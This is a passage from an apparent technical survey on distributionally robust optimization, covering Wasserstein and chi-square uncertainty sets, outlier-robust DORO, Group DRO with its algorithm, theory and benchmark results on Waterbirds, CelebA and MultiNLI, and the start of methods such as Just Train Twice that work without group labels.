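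To show that the worst case reaches this bound, take a small fraction $\gamma$ of the probability at one data point and move it a distance $\varepsilon/\gamma$ in the most damaging direction. The average distance is still $\varepsilon$. The score of the moved part changes by $\varepsilon\lVert\theta\rVert_*/\gamma$. If the loss is convex and its slope approaches $K$ far out in that direction, the average loss rises by an amount that approaches $K\varepsilon\lVert\theta\rVert_*$ as $\gamma$ shrinks to zero. Therefore

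$$\sup_{Q:\, W(Q,\hat P)\le\varepsilon} \mathbb{E}_Q[\phi(\theta^\top X;Y)] = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \phi(\theta^\top x_i;y_i) + K\varepsilon\lVert\theta\rVert_*.$$

This holds for the logistic loss, the hinge loss and absolute error if inputs can take any value. For other Lipschitz losses, the right-hand side is still an upper bound. Squared error has no maximum slope, so the result doesn't apply to it. *Regularization via Mass Transportation* (2017) also uses a family of distributions within the ball to prove a result about the worst case.

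The extra term is a norm penalty, which statisticians had long used against overfitting. For example, let $\theta = (3,4)$, $K=1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. If we measure moves by Euclidean distance, the penalty is $0.1 \times 5 = 0.5$. If we measure them by the largest change in any coordinate, the dual norm is the sum of absolute values and the penalty is $0.1 \times 7 = 0.7$, as in the lasso. Kuhn and colleagues note that many popular penalties have a similar interpretation.

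This result also shows that a generic Wasserstein ball gives little protection against spurious features. The worst case moves a tiny amount of data extremely far, which hardly resembles a new hospital or camera, and the penalty treats every direction alike. A user who knows that colour is unreliable can define the distance so that changes in colour add little to it. If they add nothing and colour can take any value, any nonzero weight on colour makes the worst-case loss infinite, so the robust model ignores colour. But defining the distance this way requires the same knowledge as choosing groups.

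For neural networks there is usually no such formula, and training resembles adversarial training, which perturbs each input to raise the loss and then updates the model on the perturbed inputs. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) replaces the fixed radius with a price $\lambda$ on moving data. With squared distance as the cost, the problem becomes

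$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\hat P}\left[\sup_{x'} \left\{ \ell(\theta; x', Y) - \lambda\lVert x' - X\rVert^2 \right\}\right].$$

For each example, the training algorithm looks for the input $x'$ that gives the highest loss after subtracting a penalty for moving away from the original input. If the loss is smooth in the input and $\lambda$ is high enough, the expression in braces has a single peak, which gradient ascent can find. The method also provides a certificate, an upper bound on the trained model's worst-case loss. It is mainly used against perturbations too small for people to notice. Standard adversarial training limits how far each input can move, whereas a Wasserstein ball limits only the average distance, so some inputs can move a long way while others stay put.

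### The guarantees and their conditions

If the distribution in use, $Q$, lies in the ball around $P$, then the model's risk under $Q$ is at most $\mathcal{R}_f(\theta)$, because $\mathcal{R}_f(\theta)$ is the highest risk in the ball. The guarantee does not cover distributions outside the ball. It also requires us to know $P$, but in practice we have only a sample from it.

Duchi and Namkoong show how quickly the worst-case risk of a model trained on $n$ examples approaches the lowest possible value as $n$ grows. For bounded losses and a chi-square ball, the gap shrinks at a rate of about $n^{-1/2}$, so halving it takes about four times as much data. Larger balls need more data. For example, if $f(t)$ grows like $t^{1.5}$ instead of $t^2$, the rate falls to $n^{-1/3}$, and halving the gap takes about eight times as much. No method can improve on these rates in general, because the worst-case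 risk can depend on events so rare that a sample may miss them.

DRO can protect groups that nobody has identified. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) considers services such as speech recognition, which often have no record of their users' demographics. It shows that if every group makes up at least a share $\alpha$ of the data, a chi-square ball of radius $\tfrac12(1/\alpha-1)^2$ (with the factor of $\tfrac12$ in the divergence) contains every group's distribution, so the worst-case risk over the ball is at least as high as the risk of any group.

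A much smaller radius is enough. A group with share $\alpha$ has weights of at most $1/\alpha$, so $\mathbb{E}_P[L^2] \le \tfrac1\alpha\mathbb{E}_P[L] = \tfrac1\alpha$, and its chi-square divergence from $P$ is at most $\tfrac12(1/\alpha - 1)$. For $\alpha = 0.2$, this gives 2 instead of 8. On the ten losses, a ball of radius 8 allows all the weight to go to the worst example, which raises the worst-case loss from 3.17 to 4. For a group with a share of 0.8%, the radius is 62 instead of 7,688.

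CVaR gives the same protection more directly, since its uncertainty set consists of every subpopulation with a share of at least $\alpha$. But most of those subpopulations are not groups anyone would care about. Hashimoto and colleagues note that the bound is close when people in the same group have similar losses. It is loose when a group with a low average loss contains a few people with very high losses, because DRO then puts weight on those few people instead of the group with the highest average loss.

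Hashimoto and colleagues also worried that poorly served users leave, which reduces their share of the data for the next model. They trained simple autocomplete systems on 366,361 tweets in African-American and Standard American English, and asked 1,000 online workers to copy tweets using them. The workers rated their satisfaction and said whether they would keep using the system. In simulations based on these answers, DRO raised the median satisfaction of the African-American English group from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share who would stay from 0.70 to 0.85. Satisfaction in the other group fell slightly. The workers were not necessarily speakers of the dialect they copied, so this is only indirect evidence about real users. The researchers advised against using the method for decisions about loans, criminal justice or admissions, where the groups that need protection may differ from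 the ones DRO picks out.

**Small balls and variance.** With a small radius, chi-square DRO penalises variation in the loss. Let $\bar\ell$ be the mean training loss and $s$ its standard deviation. Since the weights average 1, the reweighted loss equals $\bar\ell + \tfrac1n\sum_i (L_i - 1)(\ell_i - \bar\ell)$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most

$$\bar\ell + \sqrt{2\rho}\; s,$$

with equality when $L_i = 1 + \sqrt{2\rho}\,(\ell_i - \bar\ell)/s$. The formula is exact as long as none of these weights is negative. On the ten losses, $s = 1.243$, so a radius of 2 gives $0.68 + 2 \times 1.243 = 3.17$. The lowest weight there is 0.07, so the formula would fail at a slightly larger radius.

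Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, use this with a radius of $\rho/n$, which shrinks as the sample grows. Penalising the standard deviation directly generally gives a non-convex problem, while the DRO version stays convex if the loss is convex. For suitably bounded losses and a limited class of models, they prove that the trained model's true risk is, with high probability, at most its robust training loss plus a term of order $\rho/n$. This guarantee applies to new data from the same distribution, so it protects against an unlucky sample but not against distribution shift. Protection against shift requires a radius that stays fixed as the data grow.

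### Choosing the radius

With a very small radius, the solution is close to ERM, and with a very large one, a handful of examples determine it. In theory, the user can calculate the radius from the smallest relevant group's share of the data, but the result is often too large. The smallest CelebA group considered in *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) made up about 0.8% of the data, but CVaR worked best at $\alpha = 0.1$ and chi-square DRO at $\alpha = 0.3$.

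The usual practice of testing several radii on held-out data doesn't work without changes. If the held-out data come from the training distribution, a radius near zero tends to do best, because ERM is the better method for that distribution. Duchi and Namkoong suggest making the held-out data deliberately uneven. They sort the training data by label value, cut them into five equal parts and hold out 20% of each. They then train with various radii and choose the model with the lowest loss on its worst held-out part. In simulations, this improved performance on a minority group with little reduction in average performance, although the method was sometimes too cautious.

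Their other suggestion is to choose the radius using a small extra sample from a group that the model is likely to serve badly. In one simulation, 100 such examples were enough for a model trained on 1,000. The chosen model also did well on a more extreme group that was missing from both samples. This was a linear problem in which the extra sample lay between the common cases and the extreme group, so the result may not carry over to more complicated shifts.

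Duchi and Namkoong trained classifiers to recognise 120 dog breeds in real images. Accuracy on the breeds that were hardest for ERM rose with the radius up to $\rho = 10$, but larger radii reduced it.

### When DRO returns the ordinary classifier

A more basic problem affects classification, which is usually judged by the share of wrong answers. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) proved in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that $f$-divergence DRO on the error rate ranks classifiers in the same order as ERM, until the worst-case error reaches 100%. With CVaR, for example, if a classifier is wrong on a share $e$ of the training data, the worst-off share $\alpha$ contains as many of these errors as will fit, so the worst-case error rate is $e/\alpha$, capped at 1. At $\alpha = 0.2$, error rates of 5% and 10% become 25% and 50%, so the classifier with the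 lower error rate still ranks higher, whichever examples it gets wrong.

This also rules out the worst-case error rate as a way of choosing hyperparameters, because it selects the same model as the ordinary error rate.

In practice, people train on a smoother loss such as cross-entropy, hoping that a low loss will also mean few errors. Hu and colleagues proved that, with such a loss, if the model can represent any function and we know the training distribution exactly, DRO has a solution that makes the same predictions as the best classifier for the training distribution. They also proved that, for limited models and finite data, and with a single output score as in binary classification, every solution that DRO training can converge to is also a stationary point of ERM with a steeper loss, which penalises large errors more heavily. The DRO and ERM classifiers can still differ, because a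 linear model can't fit everything and a steeper loss can move its decision boundary, as it did for the typewritten digits.

On the two-bit version of Colored MNIST, no choice of $\alpha$ makes CVaR training produce the shape-based predictor. When colour and shape disagree in the pooled training data, colour is right in about 65% of cases. If a model followed shape in these cases, the examples where colour is right would have the higher loss, so DRO would give them at least as much weight as the others. They are already the majority, so the model could lower its worst-case loss by moving towards colour. In the squared-error example, the CVaR model always predicts 0 for any $\alpha$ up to 0.3, and above that it agrees with colour whenever the bits disagree. Always predicting 0 has a lower test risk than ERM but a higher one than Group DRO over label and colour.

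DRO can weight each example separately, which is a problem when some labels are wrong. A model that uses shape is wrong on a quarter of the examples because of random label errors, and DRO gives these examples more weight, just as it does the examples where colour predicts the wrong label. Hu and colleagues solve this by giving all the examples in a predefined group the same weight, as Group DRO also does.

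The comparison used eight datasets, linear models and KL balls. DRO on individual examples had a higher ordinary error rate than ERM on all eight datasets. Its worst-case error rate under changes in class proportions was higher than ERM's on five, lower on two and equal on one. Grouping the examples by class reduced this worst-case error on seven of the eight, for example from 36.6% with ERM to 22.5% on a dataset of letters. This test favours the grouped method, which was trained for exactly the shift being tested.

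### Outliers

Examples with high losses may come from a neglected group, but they may also be mislabelled or corrupted. Hashimoto and colleagues recognised that DRO conflicts on this point with classical robust statistics, which gives unusual data less weight, and left open whether one method could reconcile the two. Kuhn and colleagues note that many estimators from robust statistics result from optimising for the best distribution in the same kind of set, whereas DRO optimises for the worst.

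Zhai and colleagues tested how outliers affect DRO using COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. With the original 5,049 training examples, CVaR and chi-square DRO were less accurate than ERM, both on average and for the worst demographic group, and their accuracy jumped up and down during training. The researchers then removed the 200 examples with the highest loss under ERM, retrained, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000. On the remaining data, both forms of DRO trained stably and performed well. Flipping 20% of the remaining labels made DRO much worse again but hardly affected ERM. The label flipping is clearer evidence that outliers harm DRO, because removal may also have taken out correct but difficult examples.

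Distributional and outlier robust optimisation (DORO) assumes that a share $\varepsilon$ of the training data may be corrupt. At each step it drops the highest share $\varepsilon$ of the losses in the batch and applies DRO to the rest. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it would drop the loss of 4 from the ten examples, and the CVaR at 20% would fall from 3.0 to 1.16.

| Worst-group accuracy (%) | ERM | CVaR | CVaR with DORO | Chi-square | Chi-square with DORO |
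|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8 | 68.2 | 69.1 | 67.3 | 69.2 |
| CelebA | 53.9 | 66.4 | 72.2 | 67.8 | 68.3 |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 64.6 | 63.9 | 68.0 | 65.6 | 67.2 |

DORO improved on plain DRO in every case, though some of the differences are within the margin of error. The CelebA results also show that plain DRO can help a neural network's worst group considerably, despite the results of Hu and colleagues, but average accuracy fell from 95.0% with ERM to 82.8% with CVaR. Zhai and colleagues used group labels in the validation data to choose the settings and the stopping point, and found no satisfactory way to choose them without group labels. A user who has no group labels should therefore expect lower scores.

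DORO also can't distinguish corrupt examples from rare ones. On CelebA, the best value of $\varepsilon$ was 0.005, and the smallest group's share of the data was about 0.008. If that group had the highest losses, DORO could drop more than half of it. Zhai and colleagues prove a bound on the risk of the worst group, but one of its terms is $3\sigma\alpha^{-1}\sqrt{\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)}$, where $\sigma$ limits the typical size of the loss. With the CelebA values, this term is about $27\sigma$, which is too large for the bound to be informative.

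*Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) adds a filter like DORO's to a smoother form of DRO. The smoother form averages over distributions instead of taking the strict worst case, but without a filter it still gives outliers too much influence. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) points out that nobody has proved that DORO's algorithm converges, and shows that it can fail even at estimating a mean from contaminated data. It also argues that DORO's error bounds can be weaker than those of standard robust statistics under comparable assumptions.

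## Training for the worst group

Group DRO weights whole groups instead of individual examples, to protect against changes in how common each group is. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) gives a medical example in which a patient's group is the combination of tests that doctors ordered. Each group's share of the training data reflects what doctors ordered at the time and can change as clinical practice changes.

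Let $R_g(\theta)$ be the risk of the model on group $g$, and let $q_g$ be the share of that group in a mixture of $m$ groups. The worst mixture then has the risk of the worst group:

$$\max_{q \in \Delta_m} \sum_{g=1}^m q_g R_g(\theta) = \max_g R_g(\theta),$$

where $\Delta_m$ is the set of shares that are non-negative and add up to 1. This is because a weighted average can't exceed its largest term, and it equals that term when all the weight is on it. If two groups have risks of 0.2 and 1.0, an even mixture has a risk of 0.6, and the worst mixture consists of the second group alone. So the user doesn't have to guess the future proportions. A model with a low risk on every group has a low risk on every mixture of them.

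### The algorithm

Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier algorithm, which updated the model only on the worst group at each step, could be unstable. The dual method used for CVaR doesn't work well for groups either, because the threshold applies to each group's average loss, and small batches don't give an unbiased estimate of the resulting gradient.

Their algorithm instead keeps a weight $q_g$ for every group and changes the weights gradually. At each step, it picks a group $g$ at random, with equal probability for each group, and draws a training example $(x,y)$ from it. It then increases the weight of that group according to the loss on the example,

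$$q_g \leftarrow q_g \exp\big(\eta_q\, \ell(\theta; x, y)\big),$$

and divides all the weights by their sum so that they add up to 1 again. Finally, it updates the model by gradient descent, with a step proportional to the new weight:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\, q_g \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta; x, y).$$

The first update is called exponentiated gradient ascent. The derivative of the weighted risk with respect to $q_g$ is the risk of group $g$, so the algorithm multiplies $q_g$ by the exponential of the product of a step size and that risk. This keeps every weight positive, so no group permanently drops out of the weighted risk.

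For example, suppose two groups have equal weights and losses of 0.2 and 1.0, and $\eta_q = 0.5$. To keep the arithmetic simple, we update both groups at once. The weights become $0.5e^{0.1} = 0.553$ and $0.5e^{0.5} = 0.824$, and dividing by their sum gives about 0.40 and 0.60. If the losses stayed the same, ten updates would raise the second weight to 0.98. Normally, though, the extra weight lowers the second group's loss and raises the first group's, so the weights stop changing once the two losses are equal.

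Training takes less than 5% longer than with ERM for the same number of passes through the data, because computing the loss and its gradient takes most of the time.

Sagawa and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges if the loss is convex in the parameters. Let $\varepsilon_T$ be the difference between the worst-group risk of the average parameters over $T$ steps and the lowest worst-group risk that any permitted parameters achieve. Suppose also that the loss lies between 0 and $B_\ell$, that it is $B_\nabla$-Lipschitz in the parameters, and that the parameters come from a convex set in which their norm is at most $B_\Theta$. Then

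$$\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon_T] \le 2m\sqrt{\frac{10\left(B_\Theta^2 B_\nabla^2 + B_\ell^2 \log m\right)}{T}}.$$

Halving the bound takes four times as many steps. The bound also grows quickly with the number of groups. If all three constants are 1, four groups need about 153,000 steps to reduce the bound to 0.1, and 64 groups need about 550 times as many. The actual error may be much smaller than the bound.

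A neural network's loss is not convex in its parameters, so the proof doesn't apply to the networks in the original experiments. Later work addresses nonconvex losses. *A variance reduced framework for (non)smooth nonconvex-nonconcave stochastic minimax problems* (2026), for example, treats Group DRO as one of its applications.

### The original experiments

Sagawa and colleagues tested the algorithm on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. In the Waterbirds training data, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land. In the validation and test data, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, because the rare groups would otherwise be too small to measure accurately. MultiNLI has 206,175 training examples in six groups. The smallest group has 1,521 sentence pairs, in which the second sentence follows from the first and contains a negation.

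The researchers trained ResNet50, an image classifier, on the two sets of photographs and BERT, a language model from 2018, on MultiNLI. Both were pretrained, and both are overparameterised, meaning they have enough parameters to fit every training example. The researchers compared ERM with Group DRO under standard settings and under two stronger forms of regularisation, which limits how closely a model fits its training data. The first was a larger L2 penalty, which adds $\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert_2^2$ to the loss, with $\lambda$ raised from the usual 0.0001 to 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA. The second was early stopping, in which they trained the image models for one pass through the data and BERT for three, instead of between 20 and 300.

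| Worst-group test accuracy (%) | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard settings | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| CelebA, standard settings | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| MultiNLI, standard settings | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| Waterbirds, strong L2 penalty | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| CelebA, strong L2 penalty | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA, early stopping | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI, early stopping | 66.0 | 77.7 |

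Under standard settings, Group DRO gained 17 points over ERM on Waterbirds, nothing on CelebA and almost nothing on MultiNLI. Sagawa and colleagues conclude that Group DRO does no better than ERM without strong regularisation, but their Waterbirds result contradicts this. With strong regularisation, Group DRO was far ahead of ERM on both Waterbirds and CelebA. On MultiNLI, a stronger L2 penalty did not help BERT, but early stopping gave Group DRO a clear lead.

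Part of Group DRO's advantage over ERM on the photographs arises because regularisation harmed ERM. On Waterbirds, the penalty lowered ERM's worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 21.3%. Group DRO's gain over ERM under standard settings is about 25 points, so the 63-point gain over ERM with the penalty overstates its improvement on ordinary training. On CelebA, where the penalty changed ERM less, the gain over ERM under standard settings is about 46 points.

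### Why regularisation matters

A model with zero loss on every training example has zero average loss and zero loss on every group, so it is optimal for both ERM and Group DRO. All such models score equally on both objectives. The group weights also stop changing, because a loss of zero multiplies each weight by $e^0 = 1$.

In the two-bit version of Colored MNIST, random label errors left every predictor with some risk, so this couldn't happen. A large network that sees the whole image can memorise each training example, including those with wrong labels. It can also memorise the few waterbirds on land while using the background to classify the rest. Its training accuracy is then perfect in every group, but it misclassifies new waterbirds on land.

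Regularisation prevents the model from fitting the training data perfectly, and the objective determines which groups the remaining errors fall in. With the strong L2 penalty on Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst group in the training data was 35.7% for ERM and 97.5% for Group DRO. Regularisation also reduced the generalisation gap, the difference between training and test performance, so more of this advantage carried over to new images.

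The gap still varied between groups. For the Group DRO model with the L2 penalty on Waterbirds, accuracy fell by 15.4 points between training and test data in the smallest group and by 1.0 point in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add a term to each group's loss that is larger for smaller groups:

$$\min_\theta \max_g \left\{ \hat R_g(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \right\},$$

where $\hat R_g$ is the average training loss of group $g$, $n_g$ is the number of training examples in it, and the user chooses $C$. With $C = 2$, the term is 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the largest group, which has about 3,500 images. When the two adjusted losses are equal, the actual training loss of the small group is about 0.23 lower, which leaves room for its loss to rise more on new images.

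With this adjustment, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose only from 86.7% to 87.8%. If $C$ is too high, training favours the small groups too much. On Waterbirds, $C = 4$ raised accuracy on waterbirds on land but lowered it on landbirds on land. The adjustment has no effect on ERM, because adding a constant to the average loss doesn't change which model minimises it.

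### Group DRO and fixed weights

A simpler method is to weight each example in inverse proportion to its group's share of the training data, so that every group counts equally. Sagawa and colleagues compared this method with ERM and Group DRO. For each method, they chose the penalty and stopping point that gave the best worst-group accuracy on the validation data, which makes this comparison fairer than the earlier one.

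| Worst-group test accuracy (%) | ERM | Upweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |

Upweighting achieved most of the benefit on the photographs, which suggests the main problem there was the size of the groups. On MultiNLI, it did slightly worse than ERM, apparently because the rarest group received too much weight. Group DRO can correct this during training because it reduces the weight of any group with a low loss, however small the group is. Its average accuracy was 1.4 to 3.5 points lower than ERM's.

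One might ask whether better fixed weights would make Group DRO unnecessary. For convex losses, such weights exist. Sagawa and colleagues show that if the loss is continuous and convex in the parameters, and the set of parameters and the uncertainty set are both convex and compact, then for every DRO solution $\theta^*$ there is a mixture $Q^*$ with

$$\max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} R_Q(\theta^*) = R_{Q^*}(\theta^*) = \min_\theta R_{Q^*}(\theta).$$

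The first equality means that $Q^*$ is a worst mixture for $\theta^*$, and the second means that $\theta^*$ is a best model for $Q^*$. So the DRO solution is among the models that minimise the training loss when the groups are mixed in the proportions of $Q^*$.

For example, suppose a model has one parameter and two groups with risks $R_1 = \theta^2$ and $R_2 = 4(1-\theta)^2$. The larger risk is lowest at $\theta = 2/3$, where both are about 0.44. Equal weights give $\theta = 0.8$, with risks of 0.64 and 0.16, so the first group does worse than it would at $\theta = 2/3$. Weights of 2/3 on the first group and 1/3 on the second give the DRO solution. But to find those weights we have to solve the DRO problem or one equally hard, and we can't work them out from the group sizes.

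For non-convex losses, the right weights may not exist. In a simplified version of a counterexample from Sagawa and colleagues, there are three possible models. The first has a loss of 0 on one group and 1 on the other, the second has a loss of 0.6 on both, and the third has losses of 1 and 0. Group DRO chooses the second model. For any fixed weights that sum to 1, the second model has a weighted loss of 0.6 and one of the other two has a weighted loss of at most 0.5, so no weighting selects the second.

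### Why large models can ignore the weights

Upweighting needs strong regularisation for much the same reason as Group DRO does. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, trained models of different sizes while upweighting the small groups. On CelebA, the smallest network had a worst-group error of 12.4% on the training data and 25.6% on the test data. Networks large enough to fit the training data perfectly had worst-group test errors above 60%, although their average error was lower. On Waterbirds, they varied the number of random features in a simpler classifier. The worst-group error was lowest, at 26.6%, with 90 features, and was at least 42.4% for every classifier that fitted the training data perfectly.

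For linear classifiers trained with logistic loss, the mathematics shows why the weights stop mattering. If some linear classifier separates the training data perfectly, training can keep lowering the loss by scaling up the parameters. Let $s$ be the scale and $\gamma_i$ the margin of example $i$, which measures how far it is on the correct side of the boundary. At a large scale, the weighted loss of the example is approximately

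$$w_i e^{-s\gamma_i} = e^{-s\gamma_i + \log w_i}.$$

As $s$ grows, $\log w_i$ becomes negligible next to $s\gamma_i$. Even a weight of 100 adds only 4.6 to the exponent. The examples with the smallest margins come to dominate the loss whatever their weights. The direction of the parameters then approaches the max-margin classifier, whose smallest margin is as large as possible, as it does under ERM.

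That classifier may rely on the spurious feature because this requires less memorisation. Suppose the background gives the right answer for 95% of 1,000 training images, and the bird's shape, which is harder to read, for 75%. A model that uses the background has to memorise 50 images, while one that uses shape has to memorise 250. Memorising an image requires extra weight on its incidental details. The max-margin classifier separates the data with the smallest possible parameters, so it tends to use the background. Upweighting doesn't change the number of images to memorise, but discarding images from the larger groups does.

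In the 2020 study, Sagawa and colleagues prove a version of this argument for a linear model with one invariant feature, one spurious feature and many noise features, which the model can use to memorise examples. If the spurious feature is reliable enough and points to the wrong label in no more than about one in 2,000 training examples, a model with enough noise features has a worst-group error of at least two-thirds. Without noise features, that error can be below a quarter. These conditions are extreme, but simulations showed the same pattern when the spurious feature pointed to the wrong label in 10% of cases. With groups of equal size, larger models had a lower worst-group error than smaller ones.

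Group DRO changes its weights during training, and *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extends the theory from fixed weights to changing ones. For linear regression with squared error, each gradient step adds a combination of the training inputs to the parameters, and the weights affect only how much of each input is added. Suppose that a model with three parameters starts at zero and trains on the inputs $(1,0,1)$ and $(0,1,0)$, with labels 2 and 3. The parameters always have the form $(a,b,a)$, and the only ones of this form that fit both labels are $(1,3,1)$. Gradient descent therefore can't reach other solutions, such as $(2,3,0)$, and if it fits both labels, it ends at $(1,3,1)$ whatever the weights.

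The result requires the inputs to be linearly independent and the training loss to reach zero. Zhai and colleagues illustrate it with a linear model trained on six images of handwritten digits, five of a 0 and one of a 1. ERM, upweighting and Group DRO all converged to the same parameters. The three methods still agreed with an L2 penalty of 0.1, but not with a penalty of 10, which kept the training loss above zero.

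They prove a similar result for very wide neural networks trained with squared error. If the training loss of a reweighted, regularised network falls below $\epsilon$, its outputs differ from those of unregularised ERM by at most a multiple of $\sqrt\epsilon$, plus a term that vanishes as the network gets wider. A penalty too weak to raise the training loss therefore can't make much difference. A network can have high training accuracy without its loss being this low. On Waterbirds, Group DRO with the strong L2 penalty classified 99.1% of the training images correctly, but its loss probably stayed well above zero because the penalty keeps the parameters small.

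These theorems cover only linear models and networks of nearly unlimited width, trained for a very long time. A ResNet50 trained for 300 passes meets neither condition exactly, which may be why Group DRO gained 17 points on Waterbirds even though it fitted every training image. Zhai and colleagues point to a different loss as a possible solution. If the loss shrinks like a power of the margin instead of exponentially, the weighted loss is $w_i (s\gamma_i)^{-\alpha}$. Increasing the scale $s$ then multiplies every example's loss by the same factor, so the weights keep their influence.

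### Noisy, tiny and wrongly labelled groups

The group with the highest loss isn't always the one that most needs training. Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi (2021), in *Focus on the Common Good*, trained a linear classifier on three groups of 450, 450 and 100 examples, after flipping 20% of the labels in the first. Even a perfect model of the noisy labels would have an average loss of about 0.50 on that group, because nothing in the input reveals which labels are wrong. The other two groups had clean labels, so their losses could fall much lower. Group DRO ended up training only on the noisy group.

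In a second experiment, three groups had 499, 499 and 2 examples. The correct decision boundary rotated by 30 degrees from the first group to the second, and by another 30 degrees from the second to the third. Group DRO split its weight equally between the first and third groups, so the third group's two examples received half of the total weight. The resulting boundary is roughly the middle one, which is the best compromise for all three groups, but it depends heavily on which two examples the third group contains.

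Piratla and colleagues propose training on the group whose gradient most reduces the average loss over all groups. Their method lowered the worst-group test loss from 0.35 to 0.25 in the first experiment and from 0.77 to 0.59 in the second, where it trained mostly on the middle group. They designed these small experiments to show weaknesses of Group DRO, but they also report that their method matched or beat existing ones on seven real datasets. Their convergence proof is for the average of the group losses, so it gives no guarantee for the worst group.

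Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared Group DRO with other ways of correcting an image classifier when both the training and validation data contained very few examples of the rare groups. In Waterbirds, by contrast, the validation data are balanced. With so few rare examples, choosing the settings became unreliable. Methods that use explanations of the model's decisions generally did better than Group DRO, and the most consistent method adds altered copies of the training images. Bender helped to develop that method. The study also applied Group DRO to a model that had already learned the spurious feature, instead of using it from the start, so the comparison doesn't establish how well Group DRO works in its usual form.

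Group DRO can tolerate some imprecision in group labels. Sagawa and colleagues repeated the CelebA experiment with lipstick in place of gender and added four irrelevant attributes, such as glasses and smiling, which produced 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy over the four original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% using the correct groups and 37.8% for ERM. Lipstick is closely related to gender in these photographs, so the test provides little evidence about attributes with a weaker connection. Delzer and Bender tried to find the groups automatically by clustering maps that showed which parts of each image influenced the model. This worked poorly when the misleading feature was complex or the rare groups were very small.

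### Shifts inside a group

Group DRO assumes that the examples within each group will look like those in the training data. If the waterbirds on land were all photographed in forests, for example, no mixture of the groups contains waterbirds in a desert. Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, address this by placing a Wasserstein ball around each group. The objective becomes

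$$\min_\theta \max_{q \in \Delta_m} \sum_{g=1}^m q_g \sup_{P:\, W(P, \hat P_g) \le \varepsilon_g} \mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta; X, Y)],$$

where $\hat P_g$ is the training sample from group $g$ and $\varepsilon_g$ is the radius of its ball. As with a single ball, the training algorithm replaces the radius with a price $\gamma$ on moving data and alters the training examples by gradient ascent. It then updates the group weights using the losses on the altered examples, and updates the model on those examples with the new weights.

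Konti and colleagues tested the method on Adult, a census dataset of 47,621 people in which the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They formed six groups from race and income. The largest had 30,301 people and the smallest 501. Every level of education was equally common in the training data, while the test data kept the original proportions, so the makeup of each group differed between training and test.

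| Method | Worst-group accuracy (%) | Average over groups (%) | Gap between best and worst group (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 8.2 | 54.7 | 91.5 |
| DRO with one Wasserstein ball | 2.9 | 51.7 | 97.1 |
| Group DRO | 56.1 | 69.5 | 25.7 |
| Group DRO with a ball around each group | 61.3 | 71.5 | 19.3 |

Most of the improvement came from using groups at all. A single Wasserstein ball did worse than ERM, which fits the earlier result that a generic ball gives little protection against a particular shift. Adding a ball around each group raised worst-group accuracy by a further 5.2 points over Group DRO. But the standard deviations over ten runs were 3.9 points for Group DRO and 6.1 for the new method, so their one-standard-deviation ranges overlap.

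The difference was larger when the researchers varied the share of highly educated people in the test data from 10% to 90%. Worst-group accuracy was between 40% and 45% for Group DRO, and between 60% and 63% for the new method. The new method's figures use the best value of $\gamma$, a setting Group DRO doesn't have, although most other values gave similar results. In the main experiment, the best value was 0.0001. With such a small penalty, the limit of 100 small gradient steps per example probably restrained the changes more than the penalty did, so a user can't infer much from $\gamma$ about how large a shift the model can withstand.

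## Working without group labels, and simpler alternatives

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, and these labels can be expensive. For example, to group online comments by the people they mention, someone has to check every comment for each identity on a list. A project may have group labels only for a small validation set. It may instead have only the date and place of each example, or nothing beyond the inputs and their ordinary labels. Researchers have proposed methods for all of these cases, but in careful comparisons, balancing the data or retraining one layer of an ordinary model often works about as well.

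### Training on the first model's mistakes

A model trained briefly with ERM tends to learn an easy misleading pattern first, so many of its mistakes are examples where the pattern fails. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use those mistakes in place of group labels. Their method, JTT, trains a model for $T$ passes through the data and collects the training examples it gets wrong, the error set $E$. It then trains a new model with extra weight $\lambda$ on the error set:

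$$\min_\theta \; \lambda \sum_{(x,y)\in E} \ell(\theta;x,y) + \sum_{(x,y)\notin E} \ell(\theta;x,y).$$

On Waterbirds, the error set contained 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land, but these made up only 19% of the set. Weighting each example in the error set by 50, for example, would raise this group's share of the total weight from 1.2% to about 14%.

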